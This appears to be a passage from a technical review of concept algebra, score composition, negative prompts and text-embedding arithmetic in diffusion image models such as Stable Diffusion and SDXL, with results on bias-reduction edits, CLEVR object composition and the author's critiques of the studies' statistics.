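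Ten people rated the images. For each pair, they saw one reference image for the style, one for the subject, and three candidates in random order. The candidates were generated using the full prompt alone, concept algebra, and concept composition, which adds the unprojected style score to the subject score. Raters ranked the candidates by how well they showed the style while preserving the subject.

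| Outcome | Share of ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept algebra preferred | 0.476 | 0.023 |
| Concept composition preferred | 0.164 | 0.017 |
| Direct prompting preferred | 0.162 | 0.017 |
| All three bad | 0.198 | 0.018 |

Concept algebra won nearly half of the ratings, compared with the about 27 percent expected if the methods had been equally good. No result was acceptable in a fifth of the ratings, and concept algebra won close to 60 percent of the rest.

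The standard errors are too small. They match what 490 independent ratings would give, but ten people judged each set of three pictures, so their ratings are not independent. In the worst case, where all ten always agree, there are only 49 observations, and the standard error on concept algebra's share would be about 0.07. Its lead over concept composition would still be three standard errors, so the preference is real for these pictures.

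The linear algebra may not account for all of concept algebra's advantage over direct prompting. Wang and colleagues say they ran concept algebra as in the mathematician example, which used the original prompt for the first 20 percent of the steps. The early steps settle much of a picture's layout, so a plain power plant would already have been taking shape before any style was added. Direct prompting had no such head start. The experiment lacked a control that ran "a nuclear power plant" for the first 20 percent of the steps and then switched to the full prompt without projection. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the linear algebra.

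The study also barely tests isolation. A rater who checks that the image still shows a power plant may not notice or mind that the plant has lost a cooling tower or that day has turned to night. Wang and colleagues used no automatic measure of such changes.

### Later measurements

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, included concept algebra as a baseline when they tried to balance the sexes in pictures of 36 professions. They generated 250 images per profession and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify each image as showing a man or a woman. They then measured the deviation from an even split, where 0 means half and half and 1 means everyone is the same sex.

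The unedited model averaged 0.67, meaning the more common sex made up about 84 percent of the pictures. Concept algebra lowered this to 0.43, or about 72 percent. Two rival methods scored 0.44 and 0.55, and the new method, which edits the weights of the cross-attention layers, scored 0.22. This last comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Gandikota and colleagues adjusted their edit for each profession until the split measured with CLIP was nearly even, and then used CLIP to score it.

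The spread between professions is more telling than the average:

| Profession | Unedited model | Concept algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Supervisor | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Gandikota and colleagues found that the prompt "a person" produced 50 men in 100 images. Assuming that they used "a person" as the new prompt for concept algebra, as in the mathematician example, replacing the whole sex part of the score should have given every profession the same even ratio, with a deviation near 0 in every row. For nurses and construction workers, most of the information about sex evidently remained after the edit.

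Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, repeated the test on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and added an automatic measure of isolation, which the original experiments lacked. They made each picture twice from the same random seed, with and without the edit, and compared the areas outside the person using measures such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the pixels are closer. They also ran the edits on 14,926 captions of scenes without people, where an edit to sex should change nothing. For these they report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images and is 0 when their features have the same statistics.

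| Method | Deviation, plain prompts | Deviation, prompts with a setting | PSNR outside the person, plain prompts | FID, scenes without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.71 | 0.71 | | |
| Concept algebra, new prompt "person" | 0.59 | 0.69 | 21.1 | 2.41 |
| Concept algebra, new prompt "female person" or "male person" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 19.2 | 3.64 |
| Weight editing by Gandikota and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.49 | 21.0 | 11.65 |
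| Entanglement-free attention | 0.06 | 0.06 | 32.5 | 0.23 |

With "person" as the new prompt, concept algebra barely changed the balance, and it had almost no effect when the prompt named a setting, as in "photo of nurse in hospital". For race, the deviation rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64. The weak result with a setting fits the earlier calculation with two numbers, in which the projected edit fell further short the more the prompts differed in other respects. Park and colleagues did not test that explanation.

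The method worked far better with an explicit target. When they chose "female person" or "male person" with equal probability for each image, the deviation fell to 0.02. The direction from "a man" to "a woman" can therefore change the sex reliably. "Person" probably works less well because its score reinforces whichever sex the half-finished picture already suggests, which for a nurse is usually female, whereas "male person" keeps pushing toward male.

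The stronger edit also changed the rest of the image more. A PSNR of 21.1 corresponds roughly to a typical pixel error of 22 on a scale of 255, and 19.2 to an error of 28. For entanglement-free attention, the method that Park and colleagues propose, the error is about 6. Their method had an advantage, because they trained it with masks that confined its effect to people, and the PSNR covers only the area outside the people. Even so, changing only a person's sex should not much alter the wall behind them. Concept algebra with "person" altered the background about as much as weight editing did while changing the sex less. It did better than weight editing on scenes without people, where its FID was about a fifth as high.

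Later papers add little to these two tests. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) includes concept algebra in a comparison, but takes the figures from Gandikota and colleagues. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) still uses Stable Diffusion v1.5 and does not include concept algebra among its five baselines. There is no known test of the method on an image model from 2025 or 2026. Such a test should be easy to run, because the algorithm needs only noise predictions for several prompts at the same noisy image. The method's advantage over direct prompting might be smaller on a model that handles unusual prompts better, since the projection would have less unintended content to remove.

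## What happens when whole scores are added or subtracted?

Concept algebra adds only the part of a score difference that lies in the target concept's subspace. An older method adds the whole difference. Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline, and their raters preferred concept algebra for unusual styles. But the older method needs no spanning prompts and only one network evaluation per prompt, plus one for the empty prompt. Negative prompts, a standard feature of image generators, are a form of this arithmetic.

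### Adding scores

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derived the method from Bayes' rule. If an image $x$ should match two prompts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, then

$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) \propto p(x)\,p(c_1, c_2 \mid x)$$

Suppose the last factor splits into $p(c_1 \mid x)\,p(c_2 \mid x)$. Bayes' rule makes each of these proportional to $p(x \mid c_i)/p(x)$, so

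$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) \propto \frac{p(x \mid c_1)\,p(x \mid c_2)}{p(x)}$$

Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns this into the sum of the two prompted scores minus the unconditional one. For any number of prompts, with a weight $w_i$ for each, the noise prediction becomes

$$\epsilon_{\text{AND}} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \sum_i w_i\,(\epsilon_{c_i} - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Weights of 1 give the derived rule. With a single prompt, the formula is classifier-free guidance.

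The derivation assumes that the concepts are independent given the image. This is a mild assumption for a clean image. If you can tell from a picture whether it contains a dog and whether it shows a beach, then knowing about the dog gives you no more information about the beach. This is true even if dogs and beaches often occur together in the training data.

But the sampler applies the rule to noisy images, from which neither question can be answered. When the noise is heavy, the image contains almost no information, so the condition amounts to requiring the two concepts to be independent in the training data. A later section covers models trained on correlated attributes.

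Combining prompts by this rule also differs from joining them with "and" in English. When Liu and colleagues used the rule to combine the prompts "a dog" and "the sky", they got a dog-shaped cloud, whereas the single prompt "a dog and the sky" gave a dog under the sky. The product of probabilities is high for any picture that fits each prompt separately, and a dog-shaped cloud fits both.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes with simple solid objects. Their training images contained one to five objects, and each label gave the location of only one. They combined up to three locations and used a classifier to check whether every requested object was in place. The images passed this check 86 percent of the time for one location, 59 percent for two and 31 percent for three. The best earlier method scored 71, 28 and 7 percent.

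If each placement had succeeded independently 86 percent of the time, the success rates for two and three locations would have been 75 and 65 percent. The actual rates were lower, so combining the scores caused additional errors. For relations such as "a small brown metal sphere below a small green metal sphere", accuracy dropped from 60 percent for one relation to 3 percent for three.

### Subtracting scores

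To exclude an unwanted concept $n$, Liu and colleagues divide by its probability instead of multiplying by it. This gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{NOT}} = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_n)$$

The negative prompt in everyday image generators is almost the same thing. The software usually puts the prediction for the unwanted prompt where classifier-free guidance has the prediction for the empty one:

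$$\epsilon_{\text{neg}} = \epsilon_n + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_n)$$

At a weight of 7.5, the everyday version gives $7.5\,\epsilon_c - 6.5\,\epsilon_n$, while the first formula gives $7.5\,\epsilon_c - 7.5\,\epsilon_n + \epsilon_\varnothing$. It also needs one fewer network evaluation per step than the first formula.

Dividing by a probability is not really negation. The probability that an image does not show $n$ is $1 - p(n \mid x)$, and the gradient of its logarithm is

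$$-\frac{p(n \mid x)}{1 - p(n \mid x)}\,\nabla_x \log p(n \mid x)$$

An exact rule would therefore push strongly away from $n$ while the image looks like $n$, and hardly at all once it doesn't. The rule used in practice has a constant weight, so it keeps pushing after the unwanted concept is gone. It also doesn't specify what should replace that concept. Liu and colleagues note that the negation of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise, so they always combine a negation with a positive prompt.

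One test on photographs of faces combined smiling, glasses and sex, with some of these attributes negated. The images had the right attributes 99 percent of the time when one was specified, 93 percent with two and 69 percent with three.

### Keeping only the largest entries

Brack and colleagues (2023), in *SEGA*, add a filter. Their method, semantic guidance, starts from the ordinary guided prediction and adds an edit term for a second prompt $e$, such as "glasses":

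$$\epsilon_{\text{edit}} = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s\; m \odot (\epsilon_e - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $s$ sets the strength of the edit. The mask $m$ is 1 for the entries of $\epsilon_e - \epsilon_\varnothing$ with the largest absolute values and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. To remove a concept, the user flips the sign of the edit term. The user can also combine edits. For example, subtracting "male" and adding "female" turned a portrait of a king into one of a queen. Skipping the edit during the first steps helps the picture keep its layout.

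Brack and colleagues found that 1 to 5 percent of the entries were enough, which is between 164 and 819 of the 16,384 in a Stable Diffusion latent. They report that the difference's values are roughly Gaussian. If they were exactly Gaussian, the largest 5 percent would hold about 28 percent of the difference's squared length, and the largest 1 percent about 8 percent. The filter discards most of the difference, and the strength $s$ compensates for the loss.

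The mask is an orthogonal projection onto a few coordinate axes, chosen again at every step. It resembles the mask variant of concept algebra and has the same weakness. Each entry of the latent corresponds to a location in the image, so the mask can separate glasses from a change in the background, but it has no obvious way to separate a smile from a moustache, because the two overlap.

In one example, Brack and colleagues computed the vector for "glasses" while generating one image and added it while generating others from different prompts. Every face in the new images wore glasses. This is some evidence that a score direction can transfer from one image to another, though presumably only if the faces fill roughly the same part of the frame.

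### Why the sampler goes wrong

Even when the composed distribution is the right one, an ordinary sampler may not produce it. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, traced this to the order of two operations. To sample from the product of two distributions $q^1$ and $q^2$, a diffusion sampler needs the score you get by multiplying first and adding noise afterwards. Adding two models' scores corresponds to adding noise to each distribution first and multiplying afterwards:

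$$\nabla \log \int q^1(x_0)\,q^2(x_0)\,q(x_t \mid x_0)\,dx_0 \;\neq\; \sum_{i=1}^{2} \nabla \log \int q^i(x_0)\,q(x_t \mid x_0)\,dx_0$$

The two sides agree when there is no noise, but generally not otherwise.

A calculation with a single number, which is not in their paper, shows the effect. Let $q^1$ and $q^2$ be Gaussians with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. Their product is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1/2. After adding noise of variance $v$, the correct score and the summed score are

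$$-\frac{x-1}{\tfrac12 + v} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{2(x-1)}{1+v}$$

At $v = 3$, the summed score's pull towards the mean is 1.75 times as strong as it should be. An ordinary sampler that starts from heavy noise, takes very small steps and adds fresh noise at each one produces samples with the right average but a variance of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Du and colleagues' correction relies on the fact that the summed scores still belong to some distribution at every noise level, and that this distribution becomes the right one as the noise goes to zero. The sampler can therefore stay at one noise level until its samples follow that level's distribution, and only then lower the noise. It does so with Langevin steps, each of which moves the image a little along the score and adds a little noise:

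$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,s(x) + \eta z$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. In the one-number example, enough small steps would bring the variance to the correct 1/2.

Larger steps introduce errors of their own. A sampler can remove these errors by rejecting some of its moves, but to do this it must compare the probabilities of two images, which a score alone does not provide. Du and colleagues therefore also trained networks that output an unnormalised log probability, and obtained the score as its gradient. This doubles the memory and computation, and the more elaborate samplers can take five times as long as ordinary ones.

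The correction clearly worked on simple two-dimensional distributions. The average log-likelihood of samples from a product rose from -6.47 with the ordinary sampler to 1.79 with Langevin steps. When the ordinary sampler was given enough extra steps to use the same amount of computation, it reached only -2.92, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

On CLEVR, with the log-probability network and the best sampler, the share of images with all five requested objects in place rose from 51.0 to 72.7 percent. But accuracy rose almost as much with one requested object, from 71.0 to 91.6 percent, even though the formula then reduces to the ordinary prompted score and there is nothing to compose. Much of the gain may therefore come from better sampling in general rather than from fixing the composition.

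### Pictures that neither part contains

A correct sampler still gives the wrong results if the composed distribution is the wrong target. Bradley and colleagues (2025) show that this can happen, and their remedy is to change the formula instead of the sampler.

Suppose one model draws a single object in the lower left of an otherwise empty scene, and another draws a single object in the upper right. We want a scene with both. Neither model ever draws two objects, so both give that scene zero probability, and so does the simple product $p_1(x)\,p_2(x)$ of their distributions.

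Liu and colleagues' rule has the same problem. Its independence condition holds, because an image determines where its object is. But the rule computes a conditional distribution within the training data, and no training image has objects in both places, so that distribution is undefined.

In practice, noise gives every image some probability, so the sampler still produces something. To work out what it produces, suppose an image consists of $n$ numbers, one per location, where 1 means an object and 0 means none. An image drawn from $p_i$ has a 1 at location $i$ and zeros elsewhere, plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The unconditional distribution $p_u$ is an equal mixture of all $n$ of these distributions. If we ask for all $n$ objects at once, the locations are interchangeable, so we only need to consider images in which every number has the same value $\alpha$.

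All the $p_i$ give such an image the same probability, and so does their average $p_u$. Every ratio $p_i/p_u$ is therefore 1, and the composed distribution reduces to

$$p_u(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,(\alpha - 1/n)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The most probable value is $\alpha = 1/n$. With nine locations, each gets a ninth of an object, which is close to nothing. The rule measures each request relative to the average request, and when we request everything equally, no request differs from the average.

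Bradley and colleagues replace $p_u$ with a background $p_b$ that has zeros at every location. The same calculation then gives

$$p_b(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,(\alpha - 1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Now the most probable value is 1, so every location gets a whole object.

### Projective composition and factorized conditionals

These examples show that the definition of a correct composition depends on which aspect of each distribution we want to keep, such as the dog from one model and the painting style from another. Bradley and colleagues represent each aspect by a function $\Pi_i$ that extracts it from an image. A distribution $\hat p$ is a projective composition if, for every $i$, the extracted aspect $\Pi_i(x)$ has the same distribution under $\hat p$ as under $p_i$. For example, the dogs in the new pictures must vary in the same way as the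 dogs in the first model's pictures.

The definition allows pictures that none of the original models could make, but it gives no method for making them. There may be many projective compositions or none.

Factorized conditionals, the condition mentioned earlier in which each concept controls its own group of coordinates, are enough for the formula to produce one. In full, the coordinates must divide into groups $M_b, M_1, \dots, M_k$ such that

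1. under $p_i$, the coordinates in $M_i$ are independent of all the others;
2. under the background $p_b$, all the groups are independent of one another;
3. outside $M_i$, the distributions $p_i$ and $p_b$ are the same.

It is as if each $p_i$ took a background picture and pasted something over the coordinates in $M_i$. Everything outside $M_i$ then cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)} = \frac{p_i(x_{M_i})}{p_b(x_{M_i})}$$

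Multiplying the background by all of these ratios replaces its distribution on each group with the pasted one:

$$\hat p(x) = p_b(x_{M_b}) \prod_i p_i(x_{M_i})$$

The theorem also covers sampling. Because the groups stay independent under noise, the noisy distributions are factorized conditionals too. Composing them therefore gives the same result as composing the original distributions and then adding noise. This equality fails in general, but where it holds, an ordinary sampler is enough. The user doesn't need to know which coordinates belong to which group.

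Under these conditions, adding whole scores isolates concepts as well as a perfect projection would. The difference between the scores of $p_i$ and $p_b$ is zero outside $M_i$, so a projection would remove nothing. The choice of background therefore matters for the same reason as the choice of spanning prompts in concept algebra. An empty scene differs from a scene with one object in only one respect, while the empty prompt differs from "a dog" in almost everything the prompt implies about a picture.

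### Scenes of up to nine objects

Bradley and colleagues tested this on CLEVR by composing requests for up to nine locations. They used the models' scores without extra guidance weight.

| What each model draws | What the formula uses as background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object at a fixed location | Empty scenes | Works for several objects, then degrades |
| One object at a fixed location | One object at a random location | Fails, often with no object at all |
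| One object at a fixed location and up to four others at random | One to five objects at random locations | Can exceed five objects, with visible flaws |

In the first experiment, every scene with more than one object is new to the models. Each object mainly changes the pixels around it, so the conditions nearly hold. They do not hold exactly, because objects cast shadows and can hide each other. These effects matter more as the scene fills up, so the results get worse.

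The second experiment uses the same one-object models and changes only the background, which is now the unconditional distribution from Liu and colleagues' rule. The calculation with $\alpha = 1/n$ explains the empty scenes.

The third experiment uses the unconditional distribution as well, yet it mostly works. When scenes are cluttered, an image with an object at location $i$ looks much like any other image except at that location, so the unconditional distribution comes close to being a proper background. Bradley and colleagues worked this out for an idealised case in which each of $n$ locations independently holds an object with probability $q$. The average squared relative difference between the unconditional distribution and the ideal background is then

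$$\frac{1-q}{nq}$$

which shrinks as $n$ grows. For nine locations and a probability of 0.3 it is still 0.26, so the match is rough.

The real training scenes fit the ideal less well because they contain at most five objects, so an object in one place makes others less likely elsewhere. However, the trained network sometimes drew six objects when generating without any conditions, so it had not learned that limit strictly. This probably explains why Liu and colleagues could place more than five objects on similar data, although their derivation does not predict this. Photographs are cluttered too, which may be why the rule often works in text-to-image models.

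### Compositions that exist but are hard to sample

Style does not have its own group of pixels, so Bradley and colleagues extend the theory to feature spaces, which are any coordinates that an invertible smooth map can produce from the pixels. If factorized conditionals hold in some feature space, the composed distribution is correct in that space, even if nobody knows the map.

A change of coordinates multiplies every density by the same volume factor. The composed formula has one more density in the numerator than in the denominator, so one factor is left after cancellation, as it should be for a density. The simple product of two densities has two factors, so its result depends on the choice of coordinates.

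This covers only the noise-free distribution. Unless the map is a rotation, an ordinary sampler can fail, as it did in the four-number test described earlier. Langevin steps fixed the failure in that test, but they do not work in every case.

An experiment with coloured squares shows why. Bradley and colleagues trained a network on images with a single square in one of four places, then composed pairs of colours. Red and blue gave an image with one red square and one blue square, each in a random place. Red and yellow always gave a single yellow square. In pixel values, red is (1, 0, 0), blue is (0, 0, 1) and yellow is (1, 1, 0), so red shares a channel with yellow but not with blue.

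With just two places, A and B, the correct composition has four equally likely outcomes, since each square can be in either place. With noise, the formula gives more weight to the outcomes in which both squares are in the same place, because the shared channel makes a yellow square at A closer in pixel values to a red square at A than to one at B.

In Bradley and colleagues' mathematical version, each outcome has a small spread. If the spread and the added noise are both 0.02, the two favoured outcomes outweigh the other two by a factor of $e^{500}$. Once the noise is gone, all four are equally likely again. A sampler that has followed the noisy distributions will have nearly all its samples in the two favoured outcomes, and would have to move half of them at the very end to match the final distribution. The composition changes this abruptly even though each colour's own distribution changes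 smoothly with the noise.

The same problem appears with coloured CLEVR objects. Yellow objects composed successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. Yellow objects have about the same red and green values as the grey CLEVR background and differ from it mainly in the blue channel, where their values are close to zero. Blue, cyan and magenta objects leave that channel much as it is in the background, so their groups of coordinates are separate from yellow's. The other four colours also change the blue channel, so their groups overlap with yellow's.

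Red composed successfully only with cyan. This fits the same explanation if cyan objects differ from the background mainly in the red channel. The explanation is approximate because a shadow darkens all three channels.

According to the feature-space theorem, every pair of colours has a correct noise-free composition, because a linear map can separate them. The colours still failed to compose correctly, so correlation in the training data cannot be the cause. The failures also persisted when Bradley and colleagues added Langevin steps at each noise level.

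They also give a few examples with SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models. After fine-tuning a copy on 30 photographs of one author's dog, they added its score to the score for "an oil painting in the style of van gogh" and got paintings of the dog. "Photo of a dog" also combined well with "photo, with red hat", but not with "photo of a horse", because the dog and horse prompts both determine the main subject. Liu and colleagues' bird and flower failed in the same way, merging into an object with the shape of one and the colour of the other. These are single pictures chosen to illustrate the theory, so they can't show how often style and content separate.

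### When one network has to compose

In all these cases the user adds the scores, whereas a text-to-image model given a long prompt has to combine the concepts inside a single network. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, examines when a network learns to do this.

She proves that a conditional distribution splits into independent groups of pixels, each controlled by one condition, exactly when its score is local, meaning that the score at each pixel depends only on the pixels in its group and on that group's condition. As before, the result extends to feature spaces.

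To test this, Bradley trained networks on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects and then asked for more. The networks differed in how they received the locations:

| How the network receives locations | Most objects placed with some success |
|---|---|
| A grid marking every object | 7 |
| A grid marking one random object | 2 |
| A list of every object's coordinates | 3 |
| A grid marking one random object, with locality built into the network | 9 |

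The grid and the list contain the same information, so what the network learned depended on the format. In the network that reached seven objects, the score near a location responded mainly to that location's label, while the other two networks' scores either did not respond to the labels or responded to distant ones. The last row is stronger evidence than this correlation because Bradley changed only the architecture, keeping the second row's training data and labels, and the limit rose from two objects to nine.

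She found little locality of this kind in SDXL. For a prompt describing a dog on the left, a horse in the centre and a cat on the right, removing a word changed the score by nearly the same amount wherever she measured it. The model rarely put all three animals in the right places.

She then looked for separate concepts in SDXL's activations, using 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories. For each prompt she averaged the activations over several noise samples, subtracted the average for the empty prompt, and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The theory requires vectors for separate concepts to be perpendicular at the highest noise level. The similarities were 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories.

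The averages for an animal and an art style are less alike than those for two animals, but they are far from perpendicular. Some of the remaining similarity may come from the subtraction, since the difference from the empty prompt includes whatever all prompts have in common. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 in the activations, only slightly better than the 1.42 in pixel space, where style and subject certainly overlap. Bradley calls the SDXL results suggestive. Even perpendicular averages would not prove that the concepts are separate, because perpendicularity is necessary for separation but not sufficient.

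## Can concepts be added and subtracted in the text embedding?

Concept algebra repeats its calculation at every denoising step. The text embedding stays the same throughout sampling, so editing it takes a single addition before sampling starts and adds no computation to the denoising steps.

The drawback is that the argument from causal separability covers only scores, and no theorem connects sums of embeddings with sums of scores.

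### What the image model reads

Stable Diffusion gets its text embedding from CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP's two encoders, one for text and one for images, so that a caption's vector is similar to its own image's vector and dissimilar to those of other images. CLIP makes this comparison with one pooled vector for the whole caption, but Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers use the separate token vectors. SDXL joins the outputs of two CLIP text encoders, which gives each token a vector of 2,048 numbers. Some other image models use T5, which Google trained only on text.

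The CLIP and T5 text encoders are transformers, in which each layer mixes information from other tokens into a token's vector. The vector for "house" therefore differs between "a green house" and "a red house". In T5 the information flows in both directions, but in CLIP it flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. CLIP's vector for "car" can contain the colour in "a blue car", but in "a car that is blue" it is the same as in "a car", because "blue" comes after "car".

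Adding a vector to one token changes that token's key and value linearly, but the softmax makes the attention weights depend nonlinearly on the key. For example, suppose an image position attends equally to two tokens, and each unit of some direction added to the first token raises both its attention score and the amount of the concept in its value by 1.

| Units added | Weight on the edited token | Concept that reaches the image position | Weight on the other token |
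|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.86 | 0.05 |

The second unit has more effect than the first. The other token loses nearly all its influence, although the edit was not applied to it. A direction that did not change the key would avoid both problems, at least in this layer.

### One vector per concept value

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, ask whether the embedding of a phrase is a sum with one term per concept:

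$$u(\text{green},\text{house}) \approx u_0 + u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{house}}$$

To find the terms, they embed every combination of some colours and objects and take averages. The vector $u_0$ is the average of all the embeddings. The vector for green is the average over the $m$ green things, minus $u_0$:

$$u_{\text{green}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{o} u(\text{green}, o) - u_0$$

They prove that these averages give the closest additive approximation in squared distance. They call the resulting vectors ideal words because none is the embedding of a real word.

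A made-up example with two colours and two objects shows how this works. The three coordinates stand for greenness, being a building, and glass.

| | Bike | House |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Green | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 4) |

The glass appears only in the last cell, because a green house can be a greenhouse. The overall average is (2, 2, 1) and the green average is (4, 2, 2), so subtracting the first from the second gives the ideal word for green, (2, 0, 1). The same method gives (0, 2, 1) for house. Adding both ideal words to the overall average gives (4, 4, 3), a green building with a little less glass than before. Doing the same with green and bike gives (4, 0, 1), so a green bike now has some glass in it. Additive vectors cannot store a meaning that belongs to only one combination, so the fit spreads it over the others.

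A single unusual combination counts for less when there are more combinations. With five colours and four objects, if only the green house had glass, its share would fall from 4 to 1.6.

Trager and colleagues tested this with five colours and four objects in Stable Diffusion 2.1, treating all the token vectors of a prompt as one long vector. The ordinary prompt "a photo of a green house" gave images that reflected the contextual meaning of "green", while the sum of ideal words gave houses that were green in colour. When they computed the vector for green from "green house" alone and scaled it up, the images looked more like greenhouses. They did not select the images, but they also did not count successes. Adding a third term for the setting worked for "on the beach" and "on a street", but failed for "underwater" and "in a volcano".

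The theory behind this starts from CLIP's training. CLIP models how well a text $x$ and an image $y$ go together by an inner product of their vectors:

$$\log p(x,y) = u_x \cdot v_y + \text{constant}$$

If $u_x$ is a sum of a colour term and an object term, then $p(x,y)$ is a product of a colour factor and an object factor, so colour and object are independent for any given image. Trager and colleagues also prove the converse, provided the image vectors span the whole space. Liu and colleagues needed the same independence to add scores, and the greenhouse example violates it. For a picture of a glasshouse, "green house" is much more likely than "red house", but "green bike" may be no more likely than "red bike".

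The theorem covers the pooled vector, because CLIP compares that vector with images, but not the token vectors that the diffusion model takes as input. The pictures of green houses are therefore a separate kind of evidence.

Trager and colleagues also tested the pooled vectors on photographs labelled with an adjective and an object. The MIT-States dataset has 115 adjectives and 245 objects, which make 28,175 possible pairs. CLIP chose the right pair for 7.7 percent of the images when it compared each image with a caption for every pair, and for 11.5 percent when it used only the 360 ideal words. On a dataset of shoes, accuracy was slightly lower with the ideal words (10.8 percent) than with the full captions (12.4 percent). Additive vectors therefore lose little of the information CLIP uses to pick a label, though its accuracy on this task was low even with full captions.

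It is harder to say how additive the embeddings are. On MIT-States, the average gap between an embedding and its additive approximation was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between two embeddings. With random weights in the encoder, the figures were 0.04 and 0.10, so phrases that share a word get partly additive vectors even without training. Trager and colleagues call all these figures squared distances, but that can't be true of their results for the shoes with the random encoder. They report a gap of 0.10 from the additive approximation and 0.14 between two embeddings. If these were squared distances, replacing every embedding with the common average would leave a gap of only about 0.07, and the additive approximation should fit at least that well. I would not use these numbers to calculate a percentage of "additivity".

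Phrases with no words in common give better evidence that training matters. The vectors for king, queen, man, woman, boy and girl formed a roughly regular prism in the trained encoder but no visible pattern in the random one. Idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" fitted the additive form less well than ordinary phrases did.

### Changing one subject among several

Ideal words change the embedding of the whole prompt. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (Baumann, Krause and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the embedding of a single token. In a prompt about a man and a woman sharing a laugh, adding a multiple of an age direction to the vector for "man" makes only the man younger or older.

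The simplest way to find the direction $d$ is to embed a noun with and without the adjective and subtract:

$$d = E(\text{"an old person"})_{\text{person}} - E(\text{"a person"})_{\text{person}}, \qquad e_{\text{man}} \leftarrow e_{\text{man}} + \lambda d$$

The subscript indicates which token's vector is used, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. They average $d$ over many pairs of prompts. They compare the vectors for "person" because that token's vector already contains information about "old".

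An experiment in the 2024 version of the paper supports this choice. Baumann and colleagues took a photograph and its caption and trained a change to all the caption's token vectors so that the model would reproduce the photograph. They then kept only the part of the change that applied to a single noun. The subject named by that noun still became more like the one in the photograph, and the rest of the picture hardly changed. When they added a change learned on "woman" to "man", the make-up and eyebrows changed, but the image still showed a man.

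The absorbed adjective also explains a failure of Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that can weaken the attention to one word. When Baumann and colleagues inserted "old" into "a photo of a beautiful man" and reduced its weight, they could not return smoothly to the original man, because the word "man" still carried the information about age.

Directions found by subtraction have side effects. For example, a direction for the price of a vehicle also turned the car to face the other way. Subtraction works only for properties that can be described before the noun, because CLIP computes each word's vector from that word and the ones before it. In "a person wearing a colourful outfit", the description comes after "person", so it doesn't change that word's vector.

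Baumann and colleagues therefore also learn the direction from the image model. They add noise to a generated image and compute the difference between the noise predictions for two prompts, such as "an old person" and "a young person". They then look for one vector $d$ which, when added to the noun, has the same effect as adding that difference to the noise:

$$\min_d\ \mathbb{E}\,\Big\| \varepsilon + \lambda\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{old}} - \epsilon_{\text{young}}\big) - \epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,\ e + \lambda d\big) \Big\|^2$$

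Here $e + \lambda d$ means that only the noun's vector changes, and the average runs over images, noise levels and strengths. The full loss also weights the noise levels. The difference in the bracket is a score direction, and training compresses the score directions from all images and steps into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. The existence of such a vector is a stronger finding than any single edit, because the theory of concept algebra guarantees a direction only for one noisy image at a time.

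The directions learned on "man", "woman" and "person" also worked on "doctor", "barista" and "firefighter", and on the names John and Jane, judging by sample images.

Baumann and colleagues generated 100 images per attribute and strength in SDXL, then plotted how far CLIP judged the attribute to have moved against how much the image had changed overall. Directions found by subtraction worked about as well as learned ones when strengthening an attribute. When weakening it, the subtracted directions changed the image much more for the same effect. I have some doubts about this measure because the CLIP model that scored the images includes one of SDXL's two text encoders, so a direction could raise the score partly by suiting CLIP.

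An edit applied to only one noun can still change other parts of the image. In a picture of a woman on a sofa, making the woman older also changed the sofa and the plants on the shelves. In pictures of couples, the man's age shifted slightly with the woman's. These changes come from the image model, which has learned what usually surrounds older people and generates the scene to match, so a cleaner age direction would not necessarily prevent them.

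Leaving the embedding unedited for the first 10 of 50 steps, as Wang and colleagues did when they edited styles, reduces unrelated changes. Combining the method with Prompt-to-Prompt reduced them further but doubled the computation.

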